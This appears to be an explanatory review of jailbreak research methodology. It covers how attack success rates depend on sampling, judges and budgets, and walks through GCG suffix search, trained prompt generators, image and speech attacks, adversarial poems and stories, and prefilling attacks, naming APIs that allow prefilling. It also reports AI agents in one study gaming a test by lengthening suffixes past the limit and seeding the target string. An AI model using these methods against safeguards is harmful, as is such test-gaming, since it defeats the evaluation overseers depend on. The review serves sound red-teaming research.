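Giving each request more attempts raises the attack success rate (ASR). In a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023, changing a model's sampling settings achieved an ASR of 89%, against 31% for the gradient search of Zou and colleagues. But the first method had 392 replies per request and succeeded if any one of them was a jailbreak, while the gradient search had a single reply after its 500 steps. Chouldechova and colleagues, who examine this comparison, liken it to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

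A fair comparison gives the unaltered requests as many attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 questions to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and recorded an ASR of 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88%, under a slightly different judge. Both figures include the innocuous questions. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect with AdvBench. None of the 50 plain requests succeeded when sent to Llama 2 once. With 100 attempts each, the ASR was 100% by keyword matching, 50% by the model judge and about 42% by an informal human reading.

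Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. In Chouldechova and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, the success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% at most temperatures, but that of the best of 49 replies rose with temperature. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, however, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found that success on Llama 3.1 peaked at a temperature of about 1, then fell sharply as the replies became incoherent. The two studies used different models and judges, and some of the disagreement may come from a judge counting incoherent replies as successes.

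Too little randomness is also a problem because it can make repeated attempts identical. Zhang and colleagues discovered that they had run one attack at a temperature of zero with a fixed seed and the same prompt each time, so its 100 attempts were really one attempt repeated. They corrected the settings, reran the experiment, and recommended that researchers check how many of the replies differ.

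How results are combined across random seeds matters for a similar reason. Ehghaghi and colleagues averaged over ten seeds, which estimates what an attacker can expect from a typical run. Reporting only the best of the ten would present the result of ten attempts as if it came from one.

Stopping at the first success uses fewer queries, but a single wrong acceptance by the judge ends the run and can make the count too low. If the judge wrongly accepts a vague answer to the third query, researchers record a jailbreak in three queries and don't find out whether a specific answer would have taken 30. Stopping early also hides how reliable a prompt is, because a prompt that worked once by luck counts the same as one that works every time. False successes are more likely if the judge also guides the attack, since this may steer the attack towards answers that the judge accepts but that aren't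 harmful. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same model to help build some attacks and to score them.

Selecting the best prompts afterwards also has a large effect. For GPT-4o, Souly and colleagues' best single jailbreak had an average usefulness score of 0.74. Choosing the best of the 37 jailbreaks separately for each request raised the average to 0.95. An attacker could reach 0.95 by trying all 37 on each request, but not by using one prompt. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly argues that a success rate for one variant of an attack is incomplete without the spread across the other variants.

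The number of attempts each attack is allowed can decide which one wins. On Vicuna, another small open-weight model, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed a rewriting attack five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and a story-based attack one reply. The rewriting attack had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%. When they instead allowed the rewriting attack one search of up to five rounds and the story-based attack five replies, the story-based attack had the higher rate, 66% to 16%.

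The meaning of "step" also varies between attacks. Chu and colleagues note that the gradient search is measured in rounds of optimisation, while TAP, the tree-based rewriting attack, is measured in queries to the target. For attacks that use a helper model, they counted each change to a prompt as a step and set a limit of 50. They counted the gradient search's 500 steps separately.

### Dividing a budget between searching and sampling

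An attacker can use computation to improve a prompt or to sample more replies to the same prompt. Most search attacks use nearly all of it to improve the prompt and sample one reply at the end. Beyer and colleagues tested other ways of dividing the computation. They saved the prompts from every step of five attacks, sampled many replies to each prompt, and worked out how well each division would have done.

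One search step took as much computation as generating 35 to 392 extra replies, depending on the attack. For the same computation, generating more replies raised success by up to 37 percentage points. The table gives the results for the gradient search on 100 HarmBench requests, scored with StrongREJECT.

| Target model | 5 steps, 1 reply | 5 steps, 50 replies | 250 steps, 1 reply | 250 steps, 50 replies |
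|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1 billion weights) | 11% | 44% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 22% | 46% | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) with the Circuit Breakers defence | 1% | 7% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion), trained to resume refusing after it starts to comply | 0% | 4% | 4% | 52% |

Five steps with 50 replies did better than 250 steps with one reply on three of the models, and equally well on the fourth. A gradient step took about as much computation as 92 replies, so the shorter search used roughly one forty-fifth of the computation. Researchers who sampled only one reply could easily conclude that Llama 3.1 takes hundreds of steps to jailbreak at a given rate, when five steps with 50 replies can exceed that rate. Longer searches still helped when there were enough replies, especially on Llama 2.

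The number of replies also changed which model looked safer. After 250 steps, Gemma 3 appeared more robust than Llama 3.1 with one reply but less robust with 50.

Beyer and colleagues found that the gradient search worked mainly by reducing refusals and did little to make the remaining answers more harmful. For several of the other attacks, later prompts were hardly better than the first, so much of their success probably came from having more attempts. The study covered only models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and the best balance between improving prompts and making more attempts may be different for larger models.

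### Attacks adapted to the defence

A low success rate can mean that a model is hard to attack or that the attack was weak. Researchers often test their own defences with prompts from older papers, or with a standard search that ignores how the defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injections, which are instructions placed in material that a model reads, such as an email, to turn it against its user.

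The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The rate for one defence against prompt injections rose from 2% to 96%. The lowest success rates were 71%, against a filter that screens inputs, and 76%, against a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions. The 76% rose to 95% when the simulated attacker knew how the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. The participants collectively succeeded in every one of a selected group of scenarios, and an automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

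The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because automated judges can be fooled. They warn against comparing the percentages across defences, because they tested each defence the way its original paper did. They deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computation, so the results show that the defences could be broken, but not how little effort it would have taken.

The measured success rate against Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop harmful answers, depends heavily on the choice of attack. Beyer and colleagues' gradient search succeeded on 2% of HarmBench requests after 250 steps with one reply, and on 11% with 50 replies. Nasr and colleagues reached 100% on HarmBench with an attack adapted to the defence. The two teams used different budgets and judges, but these are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

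Weak attacks inflate step counts in the same way. Suppose it takes four useful changes to a prompt to jailbreak a model. An attack that finds a useful change every 50 steps needs 200 steps, while an attack that finds one every five steps needs 20. A paper that tested only the slower attack might report that the model withstands 199 steps, although most of those steps are due to the inefficient search.

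### Comparing figures from different papers

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. Using the same benchmark doesn't guarantee either. One paper may count the best of 50 replies and another a single reply, and the same judge may misclassify one model's replies more often than another's. Readers often can't check whether the conditions hold, because many papers define attack success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code.

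In an earlier version of Maple and colleagues' benchmark, attacks raised the share of unsafe replies by 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.6 in the 2026 version. The researchers advise against reading the smaller increase as progress in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

Comparisons within one study are safer because researchers can hold most of these things constant. Even then, using the same judge throughout cancels only the errors that affect every model or attack equally. Saving every reply lets other researchers rescore the same text with a better judge.

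Drawing largely on the recommendations of Nguyen and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues, a claim that "one prompt" or "*k* steps" will jailbreak a model needs to state:

- what one step includes, or whether the "one prompt" stays the same for every request
- how many other prompts the researchers tried before choosing this one
- the exact model, its system prompt and temperature, and any filters around it
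- the attacker's access to the model
- which requests the researchers used, how many there were, and whether they had also used them to develop the attack
- how many replies each request received, when the attack stopped, and which reply counted
- what the judge accepted as a success, how often it was wrong about similar replies, and whether it guided the attack
- how often the unaltered requests succeeded with the same number of replies
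- how many times the researchers ran the whole experiment, and how much the results varied
- whether they adapted the attack to the model's defences

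## Optimised suffixes and the number of search steps

Most published step counts for jailbreaks come from greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), a suffix search introduced by Zou and colleagues, or from methods based on it. GCG needs white-box access. It starts with a meaningless string of tokens, typically 20, and replaces one at each step.

### What the search optimises

A program can't search for compliance directly, so GCG searches for a particular opening to the model's answer, a phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. If *x* is the request, *s* the suffix and *y* the chosen opening, the loss is

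*L*(*s*) = −log P(*y* | *x*, *s*).

GCG minimises the same loss as ordinary training, but it changes the text and keeps the weights fixed. It works because a model is unlikely to refuse after agreeing, which is also why the agreeable phrases of Wei and colleagues work.

The opening is only a stand-in for what the attacker wants. In *Faster-GCG* (2024, since revised to cover models from 2026), Li, Li and colleagues point out that repeating the opening alone doesn't count as a jailbreak. Early tests often checked for little more than the opening because they used keyword matching. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), for example, followed Zou and colleagues in using a list of 29 phrases.

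Successful suffixes also do more than elicit the agreeable opening they are optimised to produce. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) prefilled the answer with such an opening, and most GCG suffixes still raised the success rate compared with random ones.

### What happens in one step

Because tokens are discrete, GCG can't adjust them gradually. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the tokens in its vocabulary are isolated points in a large space. If *g* is the gradient at one position in the suffix, the predicted effect of replacing a token with embedding *e* by one with embedding *e*′ is

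Δ*L* ≈ *g* · (*e*′ − *e*).

The estimate is good for very small moves, and replacing a token is usually a large one.

Testing every replacement would take too long. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 30,000 to 150,000 tokens, there are between 600,000 and 3 million ways to change a single token. GCG's compromise, which *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (2024) sets out in order, has four parts:

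1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, make a shortlist of the tokens with the largest predicted fall in the loss, usually 256 of them.
3. Draw a random batch of one-token changes from the shortlists, usually 512.
4. Run the model on each changed suffix, measure the actual loss, and keep the suffix with the lowest.

Even within the shortlist, the gradient ranks candidate tokens poorly. Li and colleagues compared the predicted ranking of 64 candidates with their true ranking and found a score of 0.044, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They also found that about 6% of the suffixes GCG tested were repeats. Each step therefore depends heavily on trial and error, and the number of candidates matters as much as the number of steps.

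### From 256,000 evaluations to 32,000

The original settings were 500 steps with 512 candidates each, so attacking one request took

500 × 512 = 256,000

evaluations of the model, plus 500 gradient calculations. On Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, this took Li and colleagues 49 minutes on one RTX 3090, a graphics card sold for gaming. At that rate, 100 requests would take more than three days.

Several later methods reduced the number of steps. *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* combines each gradient with those from earlier steps, so that one misleading gradient has less influence. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) introduced I-GCG, which first finds a suffix for an easy request, where the loss falls faster, and then uses it as the starting point for harder ones. The step count for a harder request doesn't include the steps used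 to find that first suffix.

That head start can be large. In Li and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, I-GCG's starting suffix had a loss of 0.567, while plain GCG finished its 500 steps at 0.350. I-GCG scored 89.6% and plain GCG 58.2%. The advantage didn't carry over to Qwen3, a newer model with 4 billion weights, where I-GCG scored 43.1% and plain GCG 47.7%.

*TAO-Attack* (2026) reports 201 to 326 steps, depending only on the meaningless string the suffix starts from, against 582 to 666 for I-GCG. It also succeeded on 90–100% of requests, compared with 60–65%. Li and colleagues, who were testing rivals to their own method and used a different judge, gave every method the same small number of evaluations on five models. TAO-Attack's average success rate was then 66.7%, hardly better than I-GCG's 64.8% or plain GCG's 65.8%.

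Faster-GCG keeps the number of steps at 500 but cuts the candidates per step from 512 to 64. It penalises tokens that are far from the current one, samples more often from the top of the shortlist, and never tests the same suffix twice. The table shows results on Llama 2.

| Search | Steps | Candidates per step | Evaluations per request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 500 | 512 | 256,000 | 65.5% |
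| GCG | 500 | 64 | 32,000 | 58.2% |
| Faster-GCG | 500 | 64 | 32,000 | 66.0% |
| Faster-GCG | 500 | 512 | 256,000 | 67.2% |

Faster-GCG matched the original GCG search with an eighth of the evaluations and in a seventh of the time, but a count of steps alone would not show this improvement. Plain GCG lost only seven points when its evaluation budget was cut to an eighth. Many of the original 256,000 evaluations therefore added little.

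The paper's best-known figure, an average of 78.1% across five models, comes from a variant called Faster-GCG++, which doubles the length of the string and can place it before the request instead of after it. At the same budget of 32,000 evaluations, plain GCG averaged 65.8% and Faster-GCG 69.5%. Better searching therefore accounts for 3.7 points of the improvement over plain GCG, and the longer string and its position account for the other 8.6.

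These percentages are also average harmfulness scores from two judges, not the share of requests that succeeded. For each request, the researchers tested the ten suffixes with the lowest loss and kept the highest score. On Qwen3.5, the newest model tested, Faster-GCG++ scored 88.7% with reasoning mode off and 37.4% with it on.

### Search algorithms devised by AI agents

People designed all of these searches, but AI agents can now improve on them. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave agents such as Claude Code more than 30 published methods and a way to test new ones, then let them develop algorithms with little or no human help. All the attacks needed white-box access.

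One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 requests the agents had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best agent-designed search succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best existing method with the same computation. The other target was Meta-SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injections. The agents' best methods succeeded on all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning.

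In one test, success meant getting a "safe" label for a harmful request, and in the other it meant getting a single fixed word in the output, so neither measured harmful answers. The computing budgets were also large. Each attack on the safeguard model could use 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs (300,000 TFLOPs), about 600 times what Ehghaghi and colleagues' gradient attack needed to reach 50% on Tulu 3. The results show that better algorithms achieve more with the same computation, but not that a few steps are enough to jailbreak a model.

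The agents mostly recombined known ideas, and some of their shortcuts show how the choice of starting point can make a search method look better than it is. Late in one run, an agent began each search from the best suffix of the previous one, lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, and searched for random seeds that gave a lower loss. The researchers classed these changes as gaming the test, because they reduced the loss on the training request but did no better on new ones. Another agent, which had to make a model print a random string of tokens, put that string into the starting text and achieved a very low loss without a better search algorithm.

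### Generators that train once

An attacker can train a second model to write attack prompts, then use it on any number of requests without a new search for each one. In the earlier cost formula, training this generator is part of *F*, the cost of finding an attack, and generating a prompt is part of *u*, the cost of using it. AmpleGCG (2024) was trained on suffixes that GCG had already found, so its low *u* depended on a large amount of earlier searching.

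Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, trained a generator without GCG or access to the target's weights. The generator is a diffusion language model, which fills gaps in a text in any order instead of writing from left to right. It proposes prompts, the target replies, and a judge scores the replies. Direct preference optimisation then makes the higher-scoring prompts more likely, and the cycle repeats.

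The attack was trained on 60 JailbreakBench requests and tested on the other 40. The table compares it with GCG and with the untrained method it started from. Every attack had 512 replies per request and succeeded on a request if at least one reply was harmful.

| Target | GCG | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) | 82% | 68% | 97% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 60% | 50% | 80% |
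| Llama 3 with Circuit Breakers | 0% | 25% | 72% |
| Llama 3 with Circuit Breakers and a filter | not applicable | 20% | 57% |

The column for the untrained method shows how much training added. On ordinary Llama 3, half of the requests succeeded without training, so training raised the success rate by 30 points, to 80%. On the version with Circuit Breakers, it added 47 points. With only 40 requests, each figure could easily be off by about ten points.

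Once its generator is trained, the attack needs no search steps, so it makes sense to count attempts instead. On Qwen2.5, the success rate was close to its ceiling after about 100 attempts, and was already higher than any other method's after 500. These counts don't include the queries made during training.

The same team also trained a generator against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with an undisclosed filter, using only the model's API. The trained generator succeeded on 85% of requests within 128 attempts, compared with 27.5% for the untrained method. The team had also planned to test OpenAI's models and had a research grant for such tests, but OpenAI suspended its account during preliminary experiments.

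All these figures depend on a judge that also guided the training, so one of the researchers labelled a sample of the replies it had accepted, without knowing which attack or target had produced them. Correcting the success rates with these labels lowered them most for the model with Circuit Breakers, but the generator still did considerably better than the other attacks. Limbach and colleagues estimate that automated judges can overstate success by up to 213%, which would make a reported rate about three times the true one.

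The correction has a weakness of its own. If a share *p* of accepted replies are really harmful, and the judge accepted *K* replies to a request, it estimates the chance of at least one real success as

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* = 0.3 and *K* = 10, that is 97%. The formula treats the judge's mistakes as independent, but a judge that misreads one reply will probably misread similar replies to the same request. The corrected rates may therefore still be too high.

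### Do ten steps suffice?

The strongest apparent evidence that very few steps are enough comes from Ehghaghi and colleagues. On the final, safety-trained version of Tulu 3, GCG succeeded on 54% of HarmBench requests within ten steps. They tested 128 candidates per step, and the first query used the starting suffix before any search had changed it. Ten queries therefore allow at most nine updates, or

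9 × 128 = 1,152

candidate evaluations, less than half a percent of the original 256,000. Nine updates can change at most nine of the suffix's 20 tokens.

Measuring what those updates achieved requires the success rate without them, as scored by the same judge. The paper plots the success rate against computation, but its text and tables give no figure for the unchanged suffix. That rate must be below 50%, because reaching 50% took far more computation than a single step. If it were 35%, for example, the search would have added at most 19 percentage points.

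Even that comparison would favour the search, because it had up to ten replies per request. A fair control would send the unchanged suffix ten times for each request, but the researchers didn't report doing this.

Judge errors add up over ten replies too. If the judge wrongly accepted 7.5% of harmless replies, independently each time, it would record a success for 54% of requests on a model that never complied. Such errors probably don't explain the whole result, because the supervised fine-tuning version of Tulu 3 reached only 31% with the same procedure and judge. Even if every one of those successes were false, the judge's error rate on that model would be below 4%. But a judge's error rate can vary from model to model, and this judge did accept some harmless replies. One of the paper's examples of a successful PAIR attack is a guide to sharing open-source software.

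The same table of results gives ten-step figures for other models, alongside ten tries with stock templates.

| Model | GCG, ten steps | Templates, ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion weights) | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 81% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 73% | 94% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 36% | 86% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) with extra safety training | 67% | 83% |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 50% |
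| Tulu 3 after DPO | 52% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, final version | 54% | 90% |

Ten templates did at least as well as ten search steps on every model. The extra safety training made Qwen3 more vulnerable to GCG, perhaps because that training used attacks in ordinary language. The 99% success rate within ten steps on the smallest Qwen2.5 may be due more to weak refusals than to the search.

Beyer and colleagues held the number of replies at one, so their figures offer a rough check. On Llama 3.1, which Tulu 3 was built from, success rose by only 15 points between five steps and 250. It therefore seems unlikely that nine updates produced most of the 54%, though the earliest updates may help more than later ones. The ten-step result is good evidence that this version of Tulu 3 is easy to jailbreak within ten queries, but weak evidence that nine rounds of optimisation caused the success.

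### Results at a single step

A single query can succeed with no further search steps if it copies a suffix that someone has already optimised. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2, optimising each one on a single request, and then tried all of them on 741 requests, nearly 900,000 combinations. Most of the suffixes also worked on other requests, though by a low threshold of at least 2% of those tested.

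I-GCG's head start also comes from earlier searching. A trained generator can produce a working prompt on its first attempt because it has learned from many previous ones. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, the first query involves no search. None of these studies measures how much one GCG update from an arbitrary starting suffix raises the success rate on a safety-trained model.

### Images, sound and embeddings

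Some models also accept images or speech, and an attacker can apply the gradient directly to these inputs. With an image, the attacker can change every pixel a little at each step, without shortlisting or testing candidates. By the FLOP approximation used earlier, a GCG step with 512 candidates takes about (6 + 2 × 512) / 6, or 172, times as much computation as one gradient on an input of the same length. For equally long inputs, 5,000 gradient steps would take about as much computation as 29 GCG steps. An image usually takes up many more tokens than a suffix, so the difference is smaller in practice.

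Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, used 5,000 optimisation steps on the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 and 4,000 on another, InstructBLIP. For each model, they produced one altered image that works with many requests, so the attacker runs the steps only once. Earlier attacks of this kind trained the image to make the model continue text that was already toxic. Kim and colleagues mostly kept that method but also did some training to make the model produce toxic words after harmless text, because the image then has to overcome the safety training by itself.

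They also measured the success rate with an unaltered image, using the same judges. The table gives their results on AdvBench for two of the four judges.

| Model | Judge | Unaltered image | Altered image | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Llama Guard 3 | 16.9% | 58.6% | 41.7 points |
| LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4o | 9.2% | 47.5% | 38.3 points |
| InstructBLIP | Llama Guard 3 | 62.1% | 83.6% | 21.5 points |
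| InstructBLIP | GPT-4o | 14.3% | 76.4% | 62.1 points |

On InstructBLIP, Llama Guard 3 (a safety classifier from Meta) gives a higher success rate for the altered image, 83.6%, than GPT-4o does. But comparison with the unaltered images shows that almost three times as much of the GPT-4o result comes from the attack. The attack is somewhat fragile, since saving the image as a high-quality JPEG, which slightly blurs fine detail, reduced the success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 58.6% to 39.7%.

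The step counts of 4,000 and 5,000 are budgets that the researchers chose, so they don't show how few steps would have worked. *SPIRIT* (2025) comes closer to measuring that for speech. It altered each recording separately, with a limit of 1,000 gradient steps. The attack reached 80% success on AdvBench after 600 to 800 steps on a Qwen speech model and 400 to 700 on LLaMA Omni. Larger steps made it fail more often.

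For text, an attacker with white-box access can optimise the embeddings directly instead of the tokens. The resulting embeddings usually don't match any real tokens, so the attacker can't type them into a chat window, and replacing them with the nearest real tokens tends to weaken the attack. *LARGO* (2025) instead optimises an embedding over a fixed number of gradient steps, turns it into ordinary-language text, and repeats the process until the text works as a jailbreak. A step count for this kind of attack therefore needs to include both the repetitions and the gradient steps in each.

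## What a single crafted prompt achieves

Someone can jailbreak a model without a search program by writing a prompt in ordinary language. When researchers and journalists report that "one prompt" was enough, they can mean any of four different things.

| What "one prompt" means | What the attacker sends | What the attacker did first |
|---|---|---|
| One message, tried once | A text written for one particular request | Wrote the text |
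| One template for everything | The same wording every time, with only the request changed | Wrote and tested the template |
| The best of a pool | Whichever template did best in earlier tests | Tested all the others |
| The product of a private search | A finished text | Perhaps hours of work or thousands of queries |

The claims can overlap, since a GCG suffix that works on many requests is both a fixed template and the product of a search. But they have very different consequences for an attacker with 200 harmful requests, who could use one template for all of them or might otherwise have to write 200 separate texts.

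Choosing the best template from a pool can also inflate its measured success rate. Suppose 100 templates each have a true success rate of 10%, and a researcher tests each one on 20 requests. By luck alone, the best template will typically succeed on about six of the 20, or 30%. If the researcher tested it again on new requests, its rate would fall back to about 10%.

### Harmful requests in verse

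In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (November 2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues reported that writing a harmful request as a poem often gets past a model's safety training. They wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian. Each uses imagery or a short story and ends with an explicit instruction on a dangerous subject, such as weapons, hacking or manipulation. They sent each poem once to 25 models from nine companies, with the companies' default safety settings and no follow-up messages. Of the 500 replies, 62% counted as unsafe.

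Here, "one prompt" means one message tried once. "Universal" in the title refers to the rewriting method, since each poem carries only one request.

The researchers also tested whether the method needs a human poet. They took 1,200 English requests from an MLCommons benchmark, covering 12 hazards, and had DeepSeek-R1 turn each into verse in a single pass. They gave it five of the hand-written poems as examples of style and told it to keep the original request and add nothing harmful. All 25 models then answered both versions, which produced about 60,000 replies. The prose requests succeeded 8.08% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's poems 43.07%.

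In the table, the last column averages the published results for each company's models.

| Company (models tested) | 1,200 requests in prose | The same requests as automatic poems | 20 hand-written poems on other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (3) | 10% | 72% | 92% |
| Mistral AI (3) | 22% | 71% | 87% |
| Google (3) | 9% | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen (2) | 6% | 62% | 80% |
| Moonshot AI (2) | 6% | 52% | 75% |
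| Meta (2) | 8% | 47% | 70% |
| xAI (2) | 12% | 35% | 40% |
| OpenAI (5) | 2% | 9% | 26% |
| Anthropic (3) | 2% | 5% | 30% |
| All 25 models | 8% | 43% | 62% |

The rise from 8% to 43% is the study's best evidence, because both figures come from the same requests, models and judges. It is larger than the 20-point rise MLCommons recorded with its own jailbreaks in an earlier benchmark, though MLCommons used different models and a different judge.

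Results varied widely between companies and between models from the same company. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to all 20 hand-written poems, while GPT-5 nano gave none. OpenAI's average of 26% combines two open-weight models, at 50% and 65%, with three GPT-5 models at 10% or less. Verse did not make every model more likely to comply. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 0.6% of the automatically generated poems and 2.3% of the prose prompts.

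Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may resist better because they fail to understand the request in a metaphor. Results for the automatically generated poems fit this within the GPT-5 family, where the success rate rose from 1.5% for the smallest model to 6.1% for the largest. But among OpenAI's open-weight models, the rate was higher for the smaller model (23%) than for the larger one (9%).

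### How much of the effect is due to poetry

The published results don't include prose versions of the 20 hand-written poems, so the 62% has no baseline. The gap between 62% and 43% also doesn't measure the value of human skill, because the hand-written poems concentrate on weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI systems escaping control, while the 1,200 requests also cover subjects such as defamation and privacy. On Claude Opus 4.1, the hand-written poems succeeded 35% of the time and the automatic ones 5%. Better writing and the choice of requests may each explain some of that difference.

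The researchers could also have had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite the same requests as, say, formal letters. Without such a control, it is hard to know whether models are vulnerable to verse in particular or to any indirect way of asking. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of metre, metaphor, unusual wording and storytelling.

The hand-written set is also small, and by the formula used earlier for benchmark sizes, a rate based on 20 replies can be off by about 18 points in either direction. One table calls these poems the "top 20", although the paper mentions no larger pool. If the researchers chose them after testing, the 62% would partly reflect that selection. The automatic poems don't have this problem, because the researchers kept more than 99% of them and dropped only those that had drifted from the original hazard.

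Some of the paper's text doesn't match its tables. The abstract puts the increase at up to 18 times the success rate for prose prompts, and the introduction puts it at up to three times. The increase across all models was 5.3 times, and the figure of 18 fits only Qwen3 Max, whose rate rose from 2.9% to 55.4%. The text also reports success rates of 45–55% for the Claude models, but the table lists 10–45%.

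The judging is a more serious concern, because the three open-weight models that graded every reply were also among the 25 models under test. A reply counted as unsafe if at least two of the three voted that way. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the automatic poems, answered them, and helped grade the answers. Five people checked 600 of the replies, and the researchers describe the agreement between these people and the model judges as strong.

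Agreement among the judges would be less reassuring. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with the correct labels for 100 harmful behaviours, and found that judges were not consistently more accurate on the behaviours where they agreed most. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, requiring at least four of five judges from different companies to call a reply harmful. An earlier panel in that study had three judges, but one confirmed 99–100% of the replies it saw, so its vote added almost no information.

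The grading instructions for the poems also count "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request" as unsafe, so a reply that complies with the poem but contains nothing useful can count as a success. Harmful replies could also be graded as safe. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) cites earlier work in which changes of style caused errors in models that check for harmful text, and a reply to a poem may well have an unusual style. Bisconti and colleagues believe their rates are probably a lower bound because they judged conservatively, but also note that model judges tend to overstate harm.

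### Harmful requests in stories

In January 2026 much the same team published a follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026). They hid harmful material in 40 hand-written cyberpunk stories and asked models to analyse the plots using Vladimir Propp's scheme for Russian folktales. They tested the same 25 models and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, again with a single message per attempt. On average, 71.3% of the attempts succeeded.

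Results varied less between companies for the stories than for the poems. The stories succeeded least often against Anthropic's models, at 47.5% on average, and most often against those from Qwen and Meta, at about 91%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe replies to 10% of the hand-written poems but to 33% or 35% of the stories (the paper gives both figures), so a model's resistance to poems does not reliably predict its resistance to stories. Success also varied by subject, from 95% for manipulation to 52% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and 46% for loss of control over AI.

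The researchers predicted that these prompts would do better than direct requests or ordinary fiction, but their results include neither for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the 71.3 points are due to the stories. The stories also already contain part of the harmful procedure, which the model is asked to reconstruct and elaborate. A judge may therefore correctly find dangerous instructions in a reply that mostly repeats what the attacker supplied. Measuring what the attacker gained would require comparing each reply with the story that prompted it.

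The same three models acted as judges, and they were again among the targets. The list of unsafe content for the stories leaves out compliant engagement, so the rule for success was somewhat stricter than for the poems. The rise from 62% to 71.3% therefore doesn't reliably measure how much better stories work. It is also unclear which prompts the breakdown by subject covers, because its heading refers to the "top ten performing prompts" but its overall figure is the same 71.3% as for the whole set.

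### The opening words of the answer

The most extreme result for a single fixed text comes from a test that left the harmful requests unchanged. The test targeted Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced in October 2026. AsiaOne reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) that the model is in the three-trillion-weight class, that Moonshot had deliberately reduced its hacking ability, and that the company planned to publish the weights.

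In the FAR.AI report *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) first asked the model directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and it complied 0.3% of the time. They then wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, using the same short text for every request, and the model gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of them. This counts as "one prompt" in that the same template is used for every request, although the template is part of the model's answer rather than the user's message.

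The 0.3% baseline shows that the model had learned to refuse requests of this kind, so the added text must account for nearly all of the compliance. "Up to" means that 99.4% is the highest rate the researchers found, and an average might be lower.

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply for it. This is possible because a chat model receives the conversation as one long text, with markers that show whose turn it is. The caller can add words after the marker that opens the model's turn. A model that appears to have started complying will usually carry on, for reasons a later section explains.

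People who use a chatbot through its website generally can't prefill an answer. Developers who use an API can do so if the provider allows it, and several do:

- **Moonshot AI** offers a feature that forces a reply to start with the developer's text. Moonshot AI's *Partial Mode*, the guide to this feature, recommends it for controlling the format of an answer, continuing a text and keeping a role-play consistent.
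- **DeepSeek** has a similar feature in beta, which DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* describes.
- **Alibaba** supports prefilling for Qwen models, and the documentation from Alibaba Cloud uses it to complete a piece of computer code.
- **Huawei** also offers prefilling as a host for other companies' models, according to documentation that Huawei Cloud updated in August 2026.

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling, in which a request contains the start of the model's answer, to control format. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, reports that Anthropic removed prefilling with Claude 4.6, so its API now returns an error for such requests. Anthropic suggests alternatives, including instructions in the system prompt.

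Removing the prefilling feature protects a model only on the provider's own servers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls its entire input, including the start of the answer, and other hosts can offer prefilling for that model even if the original developer doesn't.

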